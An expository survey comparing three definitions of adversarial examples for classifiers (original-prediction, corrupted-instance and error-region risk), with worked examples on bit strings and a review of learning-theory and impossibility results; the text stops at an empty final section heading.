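# Adversarial examples judged against the original prediction or the true label, and what robustness means under each

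## Three ways to decide that a perturbed input is an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is an image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed the pixels of photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. A person could hardly see the changes, but AlexNet labelled the altered photographs as ostriches. Researchers on spam filtering had studied similar tricks much earlier, but the 2013 paper named the phenomenon. Many papers followed on attacks, defences, and how to measure a model's robustness, meaning its ability to withstand such changes.

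Deciding that a model has made an error requires a right answer to compare against, and researchers have used three. Some compare the model's answer on the altered input with its own answer on the original. Others compare it with the correct label of the original, and others with the correct label of the altered input. All three comparisons give the same verdict when the model was right about the original and the change is too small to affect the correct label. Many papers don't state which one they use. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while working on the 2013 paper, wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no standard definition of the term and that its usage had changed over time.

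### The three risks

Let h be the classifier and c the ground truth, so that h(x) is the label the classifier gives to an input x and c(x) is the correct label. The perturbed version of x is x'. A perturbation budget r caps the distance between x and x', measured, for example, as the number of flipped bits or the largest change to any single pixel. The inputs within distance r of x form a ball around x, which includes x itself.

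In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) grouped the definitions in the literature by what the prediction h(x') must differ from for the perturbed input x' to count as an error. Under each definition, the risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has such an x' within the perturbation budget.

- Original-prediction risk = Pr[ some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ h(x) ]
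- Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[ some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x) ]
- Error-region risk = Pr[ some x' within r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

The first measures how stable the model's predictions are, whether or not they are correct. The second treats x' as a corrupted copy of x and counts an error when the model fails to predict the true label of x. The third is the probability that there is an input near x that the model misclassifies relative to that input's own true label. With a perturbation budget of zero, original-prediction risk is zero for every model, while the other two equal the ordinary error rate.

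The phrase "the true label" is ambiguous, since it can mean c(x), the label of the original input, or c(x'), the label of the perturbed one. Suppose a model reads a patient's temperature and decides whether there is a fever, defined as 38.0 degrees or higher, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 degrees moves a reading of 37.9 to 38.1. A perfect model switches from "no fever" to "fever" and is right both times, yet the changed reading is an adversarial example under the original-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions. A model that always answers "no fever" is wrong at 38.1, but its answer matches both its original prediction and the original label, so the changed reading is an adversarial example only under the error-region definition.

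Nobody has written down the function c, either. For photographs, human judgement usually stands in for it, and Goodfellow regards human labellers as perhaps the best approximation to the truth there, but not as its definition. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports an experiment meant to mislead people as well as machines. The distinction mattered there because if human answers defined the truth, an adversarial example for a human would be impossible. The experiment counted an altered image as misclassified when the answer differed from the label people had given the clean image, and the paper explicitly assumes that small changes don't alter the true class.

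Other papers use different names for these definitions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", because the model must give one label throughout the ball, and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", because the model must match the truth at every point in it. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) calls the error-region version "true label loss". Its "stability loss" is the corrupted-instance definition, although the name suggests the original-prediction one, because the formula compares the model's answer with the true label of x.

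| Definition | x' counts when | Other names | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-prediction | h(x') ≠ h(x) | prediction change (PC) | the model alone |
| Corrupted-instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) | CI; constant in the ball; stability loss | the label of x |
| Error-region | h(x') ≠ c(x') | ER; exact in the ball; true label loss | the label of every x' |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. A test set has labels only for its own inputs, not for the points around them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) therefore judges error-region risk to be typically unmeasurable and uses corrupted instances instead. It also rejects the original-prediction definition for its purpose, because a network that always gives the same incorrect answer would count as robust.

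Gourdeau and colleagues choose the error-region definition despite its drawback. They think an attacker's power should come from making the model and the truth differ, and that a definition misses this if the truth itself can fail to be robust under it. The problem grows with the perturbation budget. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that once the budget covers the whole input space, a constant function has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the ground truth has the lowest error-region risk. Diochnos and colleagues suggest a way to accommodate both concerns, which is to keep the error-region definition as the meaning of robustness and treat the other two as possible approximations when c(x') is unavailable. How good the approximation is depends on the model and the data, and has to be checked empirically.

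### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions under which the three definitions agree. Initial correctness means the model is right on the original input, h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, c(x') = c(x).

If initial correctness holds for every input, h(x) = c(x), so the original-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If truth proximity holds, c(x) = c(x'), so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. Both assumptions are needed to equate the original-prediction and error-region definitions. For example, a perfect classifier satisfies initial correctness and has zero error-region risk at any budget, but its original-prediction risk can still be large if true labels change within the ball.

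The scores can be close even when neither assumption holds for every input. Corrupted-instance and error-region risk differ by at most the share of inputs whose true label changes within the budget, because the two conditions are identical on all other inputs. Original-prediction and corrupted-instance risk differ by at most the model's ordinary error rate, so the gap is at most one percentage point for a classifier that is 99% accurate and at most twenty for one that is 80% accurate.

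### Who used which

Szegedy and colleagues search for the smallest change to an image x that makes the model output a label l, which it does not currently assign to x, while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. The true label does not appear in this optimisation problem, and a change succeeds by moving the model from its original prediction to l. Diochnos and colleagues therefore place the paper under the original-prediction definition. The paper's text, however, also assumes that the model classifies the original image correctly and that tiny perturbations do not normally change the underlying class, so it describes the perturbed images as misclassified.

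The corrupted-instance definition came into practical use through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), although theorists, including Feige and colleagues, had worked with corrupted inputs before. Mądry and colleagues draw an image x with its label y, let the attacker pick the permitted change that maximizes the model's loss against y, and train the model to keep the average of that worst-case loss small. The label y belongs to the original image and stays fixed while the attacker searches. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is exactly the corrupted-instance risk, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) explains.

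Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used the error-region definition without naming it. Their data are points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point lies on. A point's radius determines its true label, even if the point was never sampled. They could therefore define an error set, the points that the model mislabels, and ask how far a typical point is from it. The error-region risk is the probability that a random point's distance to this set is smaller than the budget.

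Some authors combine several conditions. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count x' only if the model labelled x correctly, the true label is the same at x and x', and the model labels x' wrongly. They argue that a mistake on the unaltered input is a standard error and should not be credited to an attacker. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses essentially the same hybrid definition. Because it requires initial correctness and an unchanged true label, inputs that violate either condition are excluded rather than making the definitions disagree. A tester who uses the hybrid must report ordinary mistakes separately, because it does not count them.

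### From one score to another

Splitting the inputs by whether the model labels x correctly gives a fixed relation between original-prediction risk and corrupted-instance risk.

Where it is right, h(x) equals c(x). Any x' that changes the prediction also contradicts the original label, and the reverse, so the input counts under both definitions or under neither. Where the model is wrong, the input counts as a corrupted-instance failure before the attacker does anything, because x lies in its own ball and h(x) already differs from c(x). Under the original-prediction definition the same input counts only if some x' makes the model change its mind. The two definitions therefore part company on just one group: inputs that the model mislabels and goes on giving the same wrong label to under every permitted change. Call these stably wrong. Then

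corrupted-instance risk = original-prediction risk + share of stably wrong inputs.

The identity requires no assumption about c(x'), and it holds for any number of classes. Here it is on 100 test images.

| | Some change flips the answer | No change flips it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on the original | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Model wrong on the original | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

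The model labels 80 of the 100 unchanged images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. An attacker can change its answer on 32 images, 20 that it originally got right and 12 that it got wrong, so the flip rate, or original-prediction risk, is 32%. Corrupted-instance risk is 40% because it counts those 20 vulnerable right answers and all 20 wrong ones, including the 8 that no permitted change can alter. Robust accuracy, the share of images on which the model gives the original true label under every permitted change, is the remaining 60%.

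Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate, which is usually the share of successes among images the model first classified correctly, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. Under the hybrid definition of Suggala and colleagues, the same 20 images count as errors if their true labels don't change, but the rate is calculated over all 100 images, which gives 20%. The failure rate of one model on one test set can therefore be 20, 25, 32 or 40%, depending on the definition. The term "adversarial accuracy" also has more than one meaning in the literature.

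Error-region risk is missing from this list because the table does not determine it. It is at least 20%, because the 20 wrong images are errors even without a perturbation. If truth proximity holds, it is 40%. Without that assumption, it could be anything up to 100%, because each of the 60 apparently safe images might have a neighbour whose true label differs while the model's prediction stays the same.

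On some of the 12 images in the lower left cell, the attacker's change may correct the model's mistake. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) introduced the term "natural adversarial images" for unaltered inputs that a model misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible modification. Each such correction raises the flip rate but does not change robust accuracy. A defence that only kept the model's answers from changing on those 12 images would cut the flip rate from 32% to 20% without correcting any of them.

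In the extreme case, the model gives every image the same label. On ten equally common classes, its flip rate and attack success rate are both zero because no perturbation changes its answers, but its robust accuracy is only 10% because it is right on just one class. A low flip rate or attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without clean accuracy. Multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the attack success rate gives robust accuracy, so 80% times 75% gives the 60% above.

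All these figures assume that the tester has found every successful change. But testers can only run a limited search, and when an attack fails, a change it did not try might still succeed. So measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real value, while measured flip rates and success rates tend to be too low.

### Four recent choices

Theorists who study robust learning use the corrupted-instance definition more often, but some use the error-region definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* adopts the error-region definition, partly because the corrupted-instance risk is much better understood. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) calls the two notions "in some respects contradictory".

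Experimenters have not settled on one definition either. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) present the original-prediction definition as a common one, list the other two, and write a single risk formula that can use any of the three. They reason that the definitions are nearly equivalent when models are accurate and perturbations are small. That is fair under those conditions, but how much the definitions differ still depends on each model's accuracy and the size of each perturbation budget.

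Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use a hybrid definition, under which x' is an adversarial example only if the model classifies x correctly and x' incorrectly. They question this definition themselves, asking whether an original input that the model mislabels should count as an adversarial example of a close neighbour that it labels correctly. They keep the definition, and remark that researchers have never agreed on which metric truly represents robustness.

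Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, test robustness with perturbations that correct a wrong prediction. They describe robustness in words as keeping predictions consistent, but their formula for an adversarial example compares the model's answer with the true label of the original. Their audit starts by giving some training images a false label. After training, they keep the images on which the model has learned the false label and search for a small change that brings back the true one. They ran the audit on a model defended by the training method of Mądry and colleagues, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with false labels on 1% of the training images. They recovered the true label for 91.10% of the images on which the model had learned the false one, whereas the ordinary attack success rate at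 the same budget was 36.82%. They had picked images likely to lie near the model's decision boundary, so the gap is weak evidence about everyday mistakes. Each recovery turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it would add to the flip rate but not to corrupted-instance risk or the attack success rate, when these are measured against the true labels.

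## A simple logical rule on strings of bits

With strings of bits, unlike with photographs, a researcher can choose the true rule and calculate all three risks by hand. The smallest useful case has two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true label is the first bit, and the attacker may flip one bit. One classifier is perfect and outputs the first bit, while the other outputs 0 for every string.

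| Classifier | Ordinary error | Original-prediction risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the first bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always outputs 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The attacker can flip the first bit of any string. The perfect classifier's new output then differs from both its old output and the old label, so every string counts as a failure under the original-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions. Its error-region risk is zero, because the new output is the correct label for the new string. The constant classifier never changes its output, so its original-prediction risk is zero. Its corrupted-instance risk is one half, because it is always wrong on the half of the strings that start with 1. Its error-region risk is 1, because every string either starts with 1 or is one flip away from a string that does. The constant classifier therefore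 has lower risk than the perfect one under the original-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions, and higher risk under the error-region definition.

No classifier can get its corrupted-instance risk below 1/2 here. To do so, it would have to withstand the attack on at least three of the four strings, including one that starts with 0 and one that starts with 1. Each string's ball contains three of the four strings, so these two balls overlap, and the classifier would have to output both 0 and 1 on the overlap. The attacker has destroyed the information about the original first bit, so 1/2 fairly describes the position of someone who receives the altered string as a damaged message and wants to recover that bit. The perfect classifier has still made no mistake if the altered string is itself what needs a label.

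### Rules that an algorithm has to learn

Diochnos and colleagues made the same comparison for rules that an algorithm learns from examples. They chose monotone conjunctions, which label a string 1 if every bit on the rule's list is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true rule c lists bits 1, 2 and 3, and the learned rule h lists bits 1, 2, 4 and 5. Bits 1 and 2 are mutual variables, because both rules list them. Bit 3 is undiscovered, and bits 4 and 5 are wrong. The lengths of the lists, |c| and |h|, are 3 and 4. On uniformly random strings, the two rules disagree one time in eight.

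Besides risk at a fixed budget, Diochnos and colleagues calculated robustness, which they define as the average number of flips an attacker needs to turn a random string into an adversarial example. More flips mean a more robust classifier. They proved the following for uniformly random strings:

- Original-prediction robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).
- Corrupted-instance robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.
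- Error-region robustness lies between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1, unless h = c, in which case it is infinite.

The learned rule gives most random strings the label 0. To change that label, the attacker must switch on every listed bit that is currently 0, which is half of the list on average. This gives the first term of the original-prediction formula. With probability 2^(−|h|), all the listed bits are already 1 and a single flip changes the prediction to 0, which adds the small second term. The true rule does not affect this calculation, and it has only a small effect under the corrupted-instance definition, where strings that the model already mislabels need no flips.

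To reach the error region, the attacker needs a string that satisfies one of the two rules but not the other. The way that flips the fewest bits is usually to satisfy the shorter list and leave at least one 0 on the longer one, which is why the minimum of the two lengths appears. When the true rule is the shorter one, the attacker changes the string's true label from 0 to 1 while the model still outputs 0, which is an invariance error. Like the missed fever at 38.1 degrees, it counts only under the error-region definition.

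### FIND-S and the Swapping Algorithm

The bounds are loose, so Diochnos and colleagues also ran experiments. Their first algorithm was FIND-S, a textbook method that starts with the strictest possible rule, in which every bit must be 1. For each training string with the true label 1, it drops from the rule every bit that is 0 in that string, since the true rule can't require those bits to be 1. They used random strings of 100 bits and 7,232 training examples, enough by a standard bound to bring the ordinary error down to 1% with 95% probability. They tried 30 lengths for the true rule, from 1 bit to 100. For each length, they averaged over 500 runs, each with a new rule and training set, and estimated robustness on another 10,000 strings per run.

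When the true rule had 8 bits or fewer, FIND-S always found it. With 20 bits or more, it almost always learned nothing. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying a 20-bit rule, so 7,232 examples rarely include one with the label 1. Without such an example, FIND-S returns the list of all 100 bits it started with.

| True rule | What FIND-S returns | Original-prediction robustness | Corrupted-instance robustness | Error-region robustness |
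|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | the true rule | about 4 flips | about 4 flips | infinite |
| 20 bits | almost always all 100 bits | about 50 flips | about 50 flips | about 10 flips |

If FIND-S had learned nothing about the 8-bit rule either, its original-prediction robustness on that task would have been about 50 flips instead of 4. The ranking reverses as it does with two bits, but here a respectable algorithm produced the bad classifier, and its ordinary error on the 20-bit task is only about one in a million.

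The risks differ even more at a fixed budget. If an attacker may flip 21 bits, the formulas that Diochnos and colleagues derived give the 100-bit list an original-prediction risk of about two in a billion, a corrupted-instance risk of about one in a million, and an error-region risk of 100%. High accuracy does not prevent this disagreement, because 21 flips are enough to change the true label of any string under a 20-bit rule.

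The gap depends on an extreme imbalance, since practically every random string has the true label 0. Diochnos and colleagues say their results don't cover the distributions behind images or voices. But fraud detectors also look for a rare class. A fraudster who edits a legitimate-looking transaction until it steals money, without changing the detector's output, is doing what the attacker does to the 100-bit string.

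The gap nearly closes with the second algorithm, the Swapping Algorithm, which comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolution as a kind of learning. It keeps a short list of bits and, at each step, considers adding one, dropping one or exchanging one for another. It estimates each candidate's accuracy on fresh samples and moves to a better list if it finds one, or otherwise to one about as good. For a target error of 1%, the list never needs more than 8 bits. The algorithm recovers true rules of up to 8 bits exactly and returns an 8-bit approximation of longer ones.

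For true rules of 20 to 99 bits, all three robustness values are close to 4 flips. The original-prediction value is slightly higher than the other two because an attacker still has to change the prediction on strings that the model already gets wrong. The values are close because the learned rule is now shorter than the true one. The attacker reaches the error region in the fewest flips by satisfying the model's 8 bits while the true label stays 0, and that also changes the prediction. So the same true rule can produce a fivefold gap with one learning algorithm and almost none with another. The more accurate algorithm produces the larger gap. Against a 20-bit rule, the learned 8-bit rule is wrong on about one string in 256, far more often than the learned 100-bit rule.

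Diochnos and colleagues concluded that the error-region definition should be the default and then used it to prove limits that apply to any classifier on uniformly random bits.

### When the truth itself counts as fragile

Gourdeau and colleagues reached the same preference through a different example. A parity rule labels a string by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against an attacker who can flip one bit, for any distribution of strings. Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, adds that on uniformly random strings, a classifier that gives every string the same label has a risk of only 1/2.

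Conjunctions behave in the same way. With one flip allowed, a true rule that lists k bits has a corrupted-instance risk of (k+1)/2^k, because the attack works on strings that satisfy the rule or miss it by one bit. A classifier that always outputs 0 fails only on strings that satisfy the rule, so its risk is 1/2^k. For k = 3, the risk is 50% for the true rule and 12.5% for the constant classifier, so an algorithm that minimised corrupted-instance risk would not return the true rule. Under the error-region definition, the true rule always has zero risk, and any class of rules that an algorithm can learn exactly is also robustly learnable.

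The error-region definition makes learning much harder, though. In the standard theory, a class of rules is learnable if an algorithm can find a rule with low ordinary error from random examples, whatever distribution they come from. The number of examples needed may grow only polynomially with the length of the strings. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if the goal is low error-region risk instead, even against one flip, the only learnable classes are those with a single rule or two rules that disagree on every string.

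A variant of the two-bit example, in which the bits always match and only 00 and 11 occur, illustrates the main idea. A learner cannot tell from any number of examples whether the true label is the first bit or the second, and either guess has zero ordinary error. But flipping one bit produces 01 or 10, where the two rules disagree. Whatever classifier the learner returns, its error-region risk is therefore at least 1/2 for at least one of the two possible true rules.

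If two features always match in the data, an input in which they differ may not be meaningful, and the thesis concedes that it may be unfair to expect a learner to perform well there. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore turned to distributions in which strings that differ in one bit have probabilities within a constant factor of each other. Under these conditions, an algorithm can robustly learn monotone conjunctions if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than log n, where n is the length of the strings. When the true rule is short, strings with the label 1 turn up often enough for the algorithm to find the rule exactly. The attacker can rarely flip enough bits to satisfy a long rule and change the true label.

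If the budget grows faster than log n, no algorithm can learn the rule robustly from a polynomial number of examples, even on uniformly random strings. The proof also explains why FIND-S is not the only algorithm that fails. Suppose two 20-bit rules on 100-bit strings have no bits in common. With a probability of almost 99%, no string in a sample of 7,232 satisfies either rule, so every training label is 0 whichever rule is true. For at least half of all strings, an attacker with 10 flips can make the string satisfy one rule and not the other. Wherever the rules disagree, any classifier must be wrong about one of them, so its error-region risk is at least about 25% against one of the two. The thesis strengthened this into a lower bound on the number of examples needed, which grows by a factor of nearly four for each additional flip in the budget.

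Gourdeau and colleagues also proved that robust learning can be computationally hard, and their construction works under both the corrupted-instance and the error-region definitions. They start from a rule that is hard to learn, repeat every input bit 2k+1 times, and append the true label as one extra bit. Ordinary learning becomes trivial, since a classifier can copy the last bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change that one, so a robust learner has to learn the hard rule. But k flips can't overturn a majority among 2k+1 copies, so the true label never changes and truth proximity holds by construction.

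### Measuring error-region risk

In the bit-string experiments, the researchers chose the true rule, so they could label any altered string. Someone with a real data set usually cannot, which is why Wang and colleagues used corrupted instances instead. Diochnos and colleagues regard that as an approximation at most, and the FIND-S result shows how inaccurate it can be. A tester who had labels only for the original strings would report a robustness of about 50 flips, although an attacker needs about 10 to cause a real error, and the test data would not reveal the discrepancy.

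Gourdeau and colleagues accept this drawback but point out that they can prove an algorithm has low error-region risk without computing that risk. They also note that for real-valued inputs, it is unclear how to evaluate even corrupted-instance risk, since a ball contains infinitely many points.

*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) later strengthened this point by studying what a computer program can learn robustly under the corrupted-instance definition. It showed that a program can robustly learn some classes of rules even though no program can always work out whether a given classifier withstands every permitted change to a given input. The loss can therefore be uncomputable under the corrupted-instance definition as well as the error-region definition, and this does not necessarily prevent learning.

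The thesis considers a learner who can ask for the true label of any string near a training example. For conjunctions on uniformly random strings, the number of questions needed still grows exponentially with the attacker's budget. A stronger kind of question helps more. The learner asks whether the classifier matches the truth throughout a ball and, if not, receives a string on which it fails. Many classes become robustly learnable under every distribution if that ball is as large as the attacker's, but with any smaller ball, learning conjunctions under every distribution is again impossible.

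Under the corrupted-instance definition, the learner gets these extra labels automatically. The thesis contrasts its negative results with a 2019 proof by Montasser and colleagues that robust learning is possible under every distribution if every point in the ball around x is judged by the label of x. Their method copies each training label to every point in the ball around that example. This is valid for corrupted-instance risk, but under the error-region definition some of the copied labels could be false.

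Assumptions about the true rule can also replace labels. Balcan and colleagues designed a learner that can guarantee that individual predictions are correct if the true rule belongs to a known class. The learner checks whether all the rules in the class that fit the training data agree on an input. If they do, their shared answer must be the true label, even if nobody has labelled that input. With monotone conjunctions, for example, if a training string has the label 1, every string with 1s in at least the same places must also have the label 1.

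Surprisingly, the error-region definition can be easier to guarantee than the corrupted-instance definition, even though it is harder to test. To guarantee an answer under the error-region definition, the learner only needs the surviving rules to agree on the label of the altered input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, they must all give the same label throughout the ball around that input. The guarantee requires a known class of rules, which researchers have for conjunctions but not for photographs.

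*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a compromise in which the size of the ball varies by input, so that the model has to keep its answer constant only as far as the best possible classifier does. In the two-bit example, one flip can change the true label, so the model doesn't have to give the same answer after a flip. The perfect classifier then has a loss of zero and the constant classifier a loss of 1/2, which correctly ranks the perfect classifier as better. But the loss depends on the best possible classifier, which is unknown, so a tester can't simply estimate the loss from data. The paper offers a substitute that a tester can calculate from a sample.

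### Learning theory in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory tends to use the corrupted-instance definition, often without discussing the alternatives. In *Concave Certificates* (2026), an example has zero loss only if the model outputs its recorded label at every input within the permitted distance. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) assigns a penalty of 1 whenever an attacker can push a point into the opposite class. A book on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes robust training as requiring a model to be correct throughout a neighbourhood of each point, but also gives the goal as predictions that are "stable around typical data". These two descriptions are equivalent only if the true label is constant within each neighbourhood.

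Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines all three losses and warns that researchers who confuse them can seem to contradict each other when they do not. Liu then sets the error-region version aside, partly because the true class of a changed input is usually inaccessible and partly because the other two seem "more natural". Liu also separates perturbations that change the true class from those that don't, but the corrupted-instance definition requires the model to output the old label in both cases.

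Liu mostly studies a given source of noise rather than an attacker who picks the worst change for each input. This alters how the scores relate. If A is ordinary accuracy and S is the share of predictions that the noise leaves unchanged, Liu's formula for accuracy on the noisy inputs, judged by the original labels, is

A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S).

With 80% accuracy and 90% stability, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74%. The second term counts wrong answers that the noise corrects. With two classes, the formula holds if noise is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. A worst-case attacker would never correct a wrong answer, so the formula does not apply to robust accuracy.

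*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) makes the best recent argument for the corrupted-instance definition, and the argument does not rest on convenience. The paper studies predicting a number rather than a class. An attacker alters the input X, and the loss compares the prediction on the altered input with the outcome Y that belongs to the original. The paper defends this as a common practical situation, in which neither the attacker nor the defender knows the future value of Y. For example, someone who tampers with a river gauge changes the forecast but not the height of the flood. The right answer is still the one that belongs to the original reading, and a forecaster who matched the "true label" of the false reading would get the flood's height wrong.

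## Proofs that adversarial examples cannot be avoided

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that on certain kinds of data, most inputs lie close to an adversarial example whatever classifier one uses. The proofs all use a geometric fact called concentration of measure, but some are about inputs near a model's existing mistakes, while others are about inputs near the border between two of its answers. Only the second kind can apply to a perfect classifier, because it has such borders but makes no mistakes.

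### Concentration of measure

A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. About half of all strings therefore have at most 5,000 ones, and about 99% have at most 5,117. Flipping at most 117 bits, just over 1% of the total, can turn almost any string into one with at most 5,000 ones.

The same holds for any other set that contains half of the strings, whatever its shape. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest boundary for their size, shows that sets of the form "at most k ones" are the hardest to reach. The number of flips needed grows in proportion to the square root of the length. For a million bits it is about 1,170, or roughly 0.1% of the bits.

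Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define the property generally. A space is concentrated if, for every set that contains at least half the probability, most points lie close to that set. High-dimensional spheres, cubes, Gaussian distributions and strings of independently drawn symbols all have this property. A flat square does not, since most points in its left half are not close to the right half.

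### Close to an existing mistake

Diochnos and colleagues applied this to the set of strings that a model mislabels, the set that matters under the error-region definition. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of 10,000-bit strings. The mistakes are hardest to reach if they are the strings with at most about 4,883 ones. Even then, an attacker who can flip 117 bits can reach a mistake from half of all strings, and one who can flip 234 bits can reach one from 99%.

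For long strings of length n, about 1.17√n flips raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, and about 2.34√n raise it to 99%. Diochnos and colleagues also proved slightly weaker limits, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold at every length. Making the model more accurate helps little. By the same formula, with n = 10,000, a model that is wrong on one string in a million still reaches 50% error after about 240 flips. The only exception is a perfect classifier, because there are no misclassified strings for the flips to produce.

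Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the result to every concentrated space, with less precise numbers. Their argument assumes that mistakes make up 1% of inputs, and it uses a distance large enough that, for any set with at least half of the probability, more than 99% of inputs lie within that distance of the set. If fewer than half of all inputs were within this distance of a mistake, the remaining inputs would have more than half of the probability, so more than 99% of inputs would be within this distance of one of them. This is a contradiction, because the mistakes are 1% of inputs and all of them would be farther away than that. At least half of all inputs are therefore within this distance of a mistake, and applying the property again to those inputs puts more than 99% of all inputs within twice the distance of a mistake.

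These theorems prove that a harmful change exists, but not that an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. They also don't specify the kind of mistake. The attacker may have changed the true label while the model kept its old answer, as happened with the 100-bit lists that FIND-S returned.

### Close to a different answer

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use the original-prediction definition, so their theorem does not involve the true label. They assume that a generator produces each image from d random numbers, and that a constant L limits how fast the image can change as those numbers change. If no class receives more than half of the images, then more than 80% of images lie within distance 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, that distance is about 2% of a typical image's length as a vector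 of pixel values.

Measuring this kind of robustness requires no labels, so Fawzi and colleagues could measure it on unlabelled generated images. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of an image's norm is enough to alter the prediction on the most fragile quarter of images. For the most robust network they tested, a change of 0.2% was enough. The theorem therefore leaves most of the fragility of real networks unexplained, because a much more robust classifier would still be consistent with it.

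Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved similar results in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* for points on a sphere and for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They compare the model's new answer with the class that the original image came from, which is the corrupted-instance definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list the theorem under the original-prediction definition instead. The difference hardly matters here, because the theorem covers images that the model already misclassifies as a separate case.

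One example uses greyscale images with 10,000 pixels, a class spread evenly over half of all possible images, and a model that assigns this class to at most half of all possible images. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues, as corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, then implies that over 98% of the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance of 1 of an image that the model classifies differently. Changing every pixel by 1% of the brightness range moves an image that far.

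Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, count every possible digital image equally and make no assumption about where images come from. Their theorem covers any class that contains at most half of the possible images. For colour images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, fewer than 2.3% of the images in such a class are sure to stay in it after any 2,600 changes to their three million colour values.

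### When the true label changes too

Dai and Gifford also show that their limit is nearly the best possible, using a classifier that adds up the brightness of all the pixels and reports whether the total is above the midpoint. Suppose someone wants to know exactly this, for example to decide whether a room is light or dark. The classifier is then perfect, and its answers are about as stable as any classifier's can be. The theorem still applies, so a small change can flip its answer on most images, but every one of those flips is correct. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* calls this kind of label change justified.

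The ground truth is a function that gives every image a label, so theorems about every classifier also apply to it. If images met the conditions of Fawzi and colleagues and no true class covered more than half of them, over 80% of images would have a neighbour within distance 2L with a different true label. Truth proximity would therefore fail for most images at the distance where the theorem takes effect. A model that changed its answer there could be making a mistake or correctly following a change in the true label, and the theorem doesn't show which.

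Fawzi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about people. Either small changes can alter human answers too, or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with many random inputs, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. They note that the theorem's limits are still too loose to show that one of these must be true for generators with around 100 random inputs.

Dai and Gifford apply their theorem to a person in a room who looks at images on a monitor and either labels each one or leaves it unlabelled. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated image always gets the same one. This arrangement is a classifier, so the theorem covers it. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they look like static, small changes can turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones. These changes may affect few pixels but still be plainly visible,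 since a thousand pixels are enough to draw a line across a picture of this size. But the result counts all possible images equally, and most of the images a person would label probably look little like photographs, so it is weak evidence about how easily the true label of an ordinary photograph changes.

The error-region theorems are more informative about safety, because the altered input gets a wrong answer. The original-prediction theorems show that no useful classifier can keep its answers constant over a large enough ball, and even a perfect classifier should not do so. Neither kind of theorem proves that adversarial examples exist under the hybrid definition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, which requires the true label to stay the same.

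### Robust classifiers for small, separate classes

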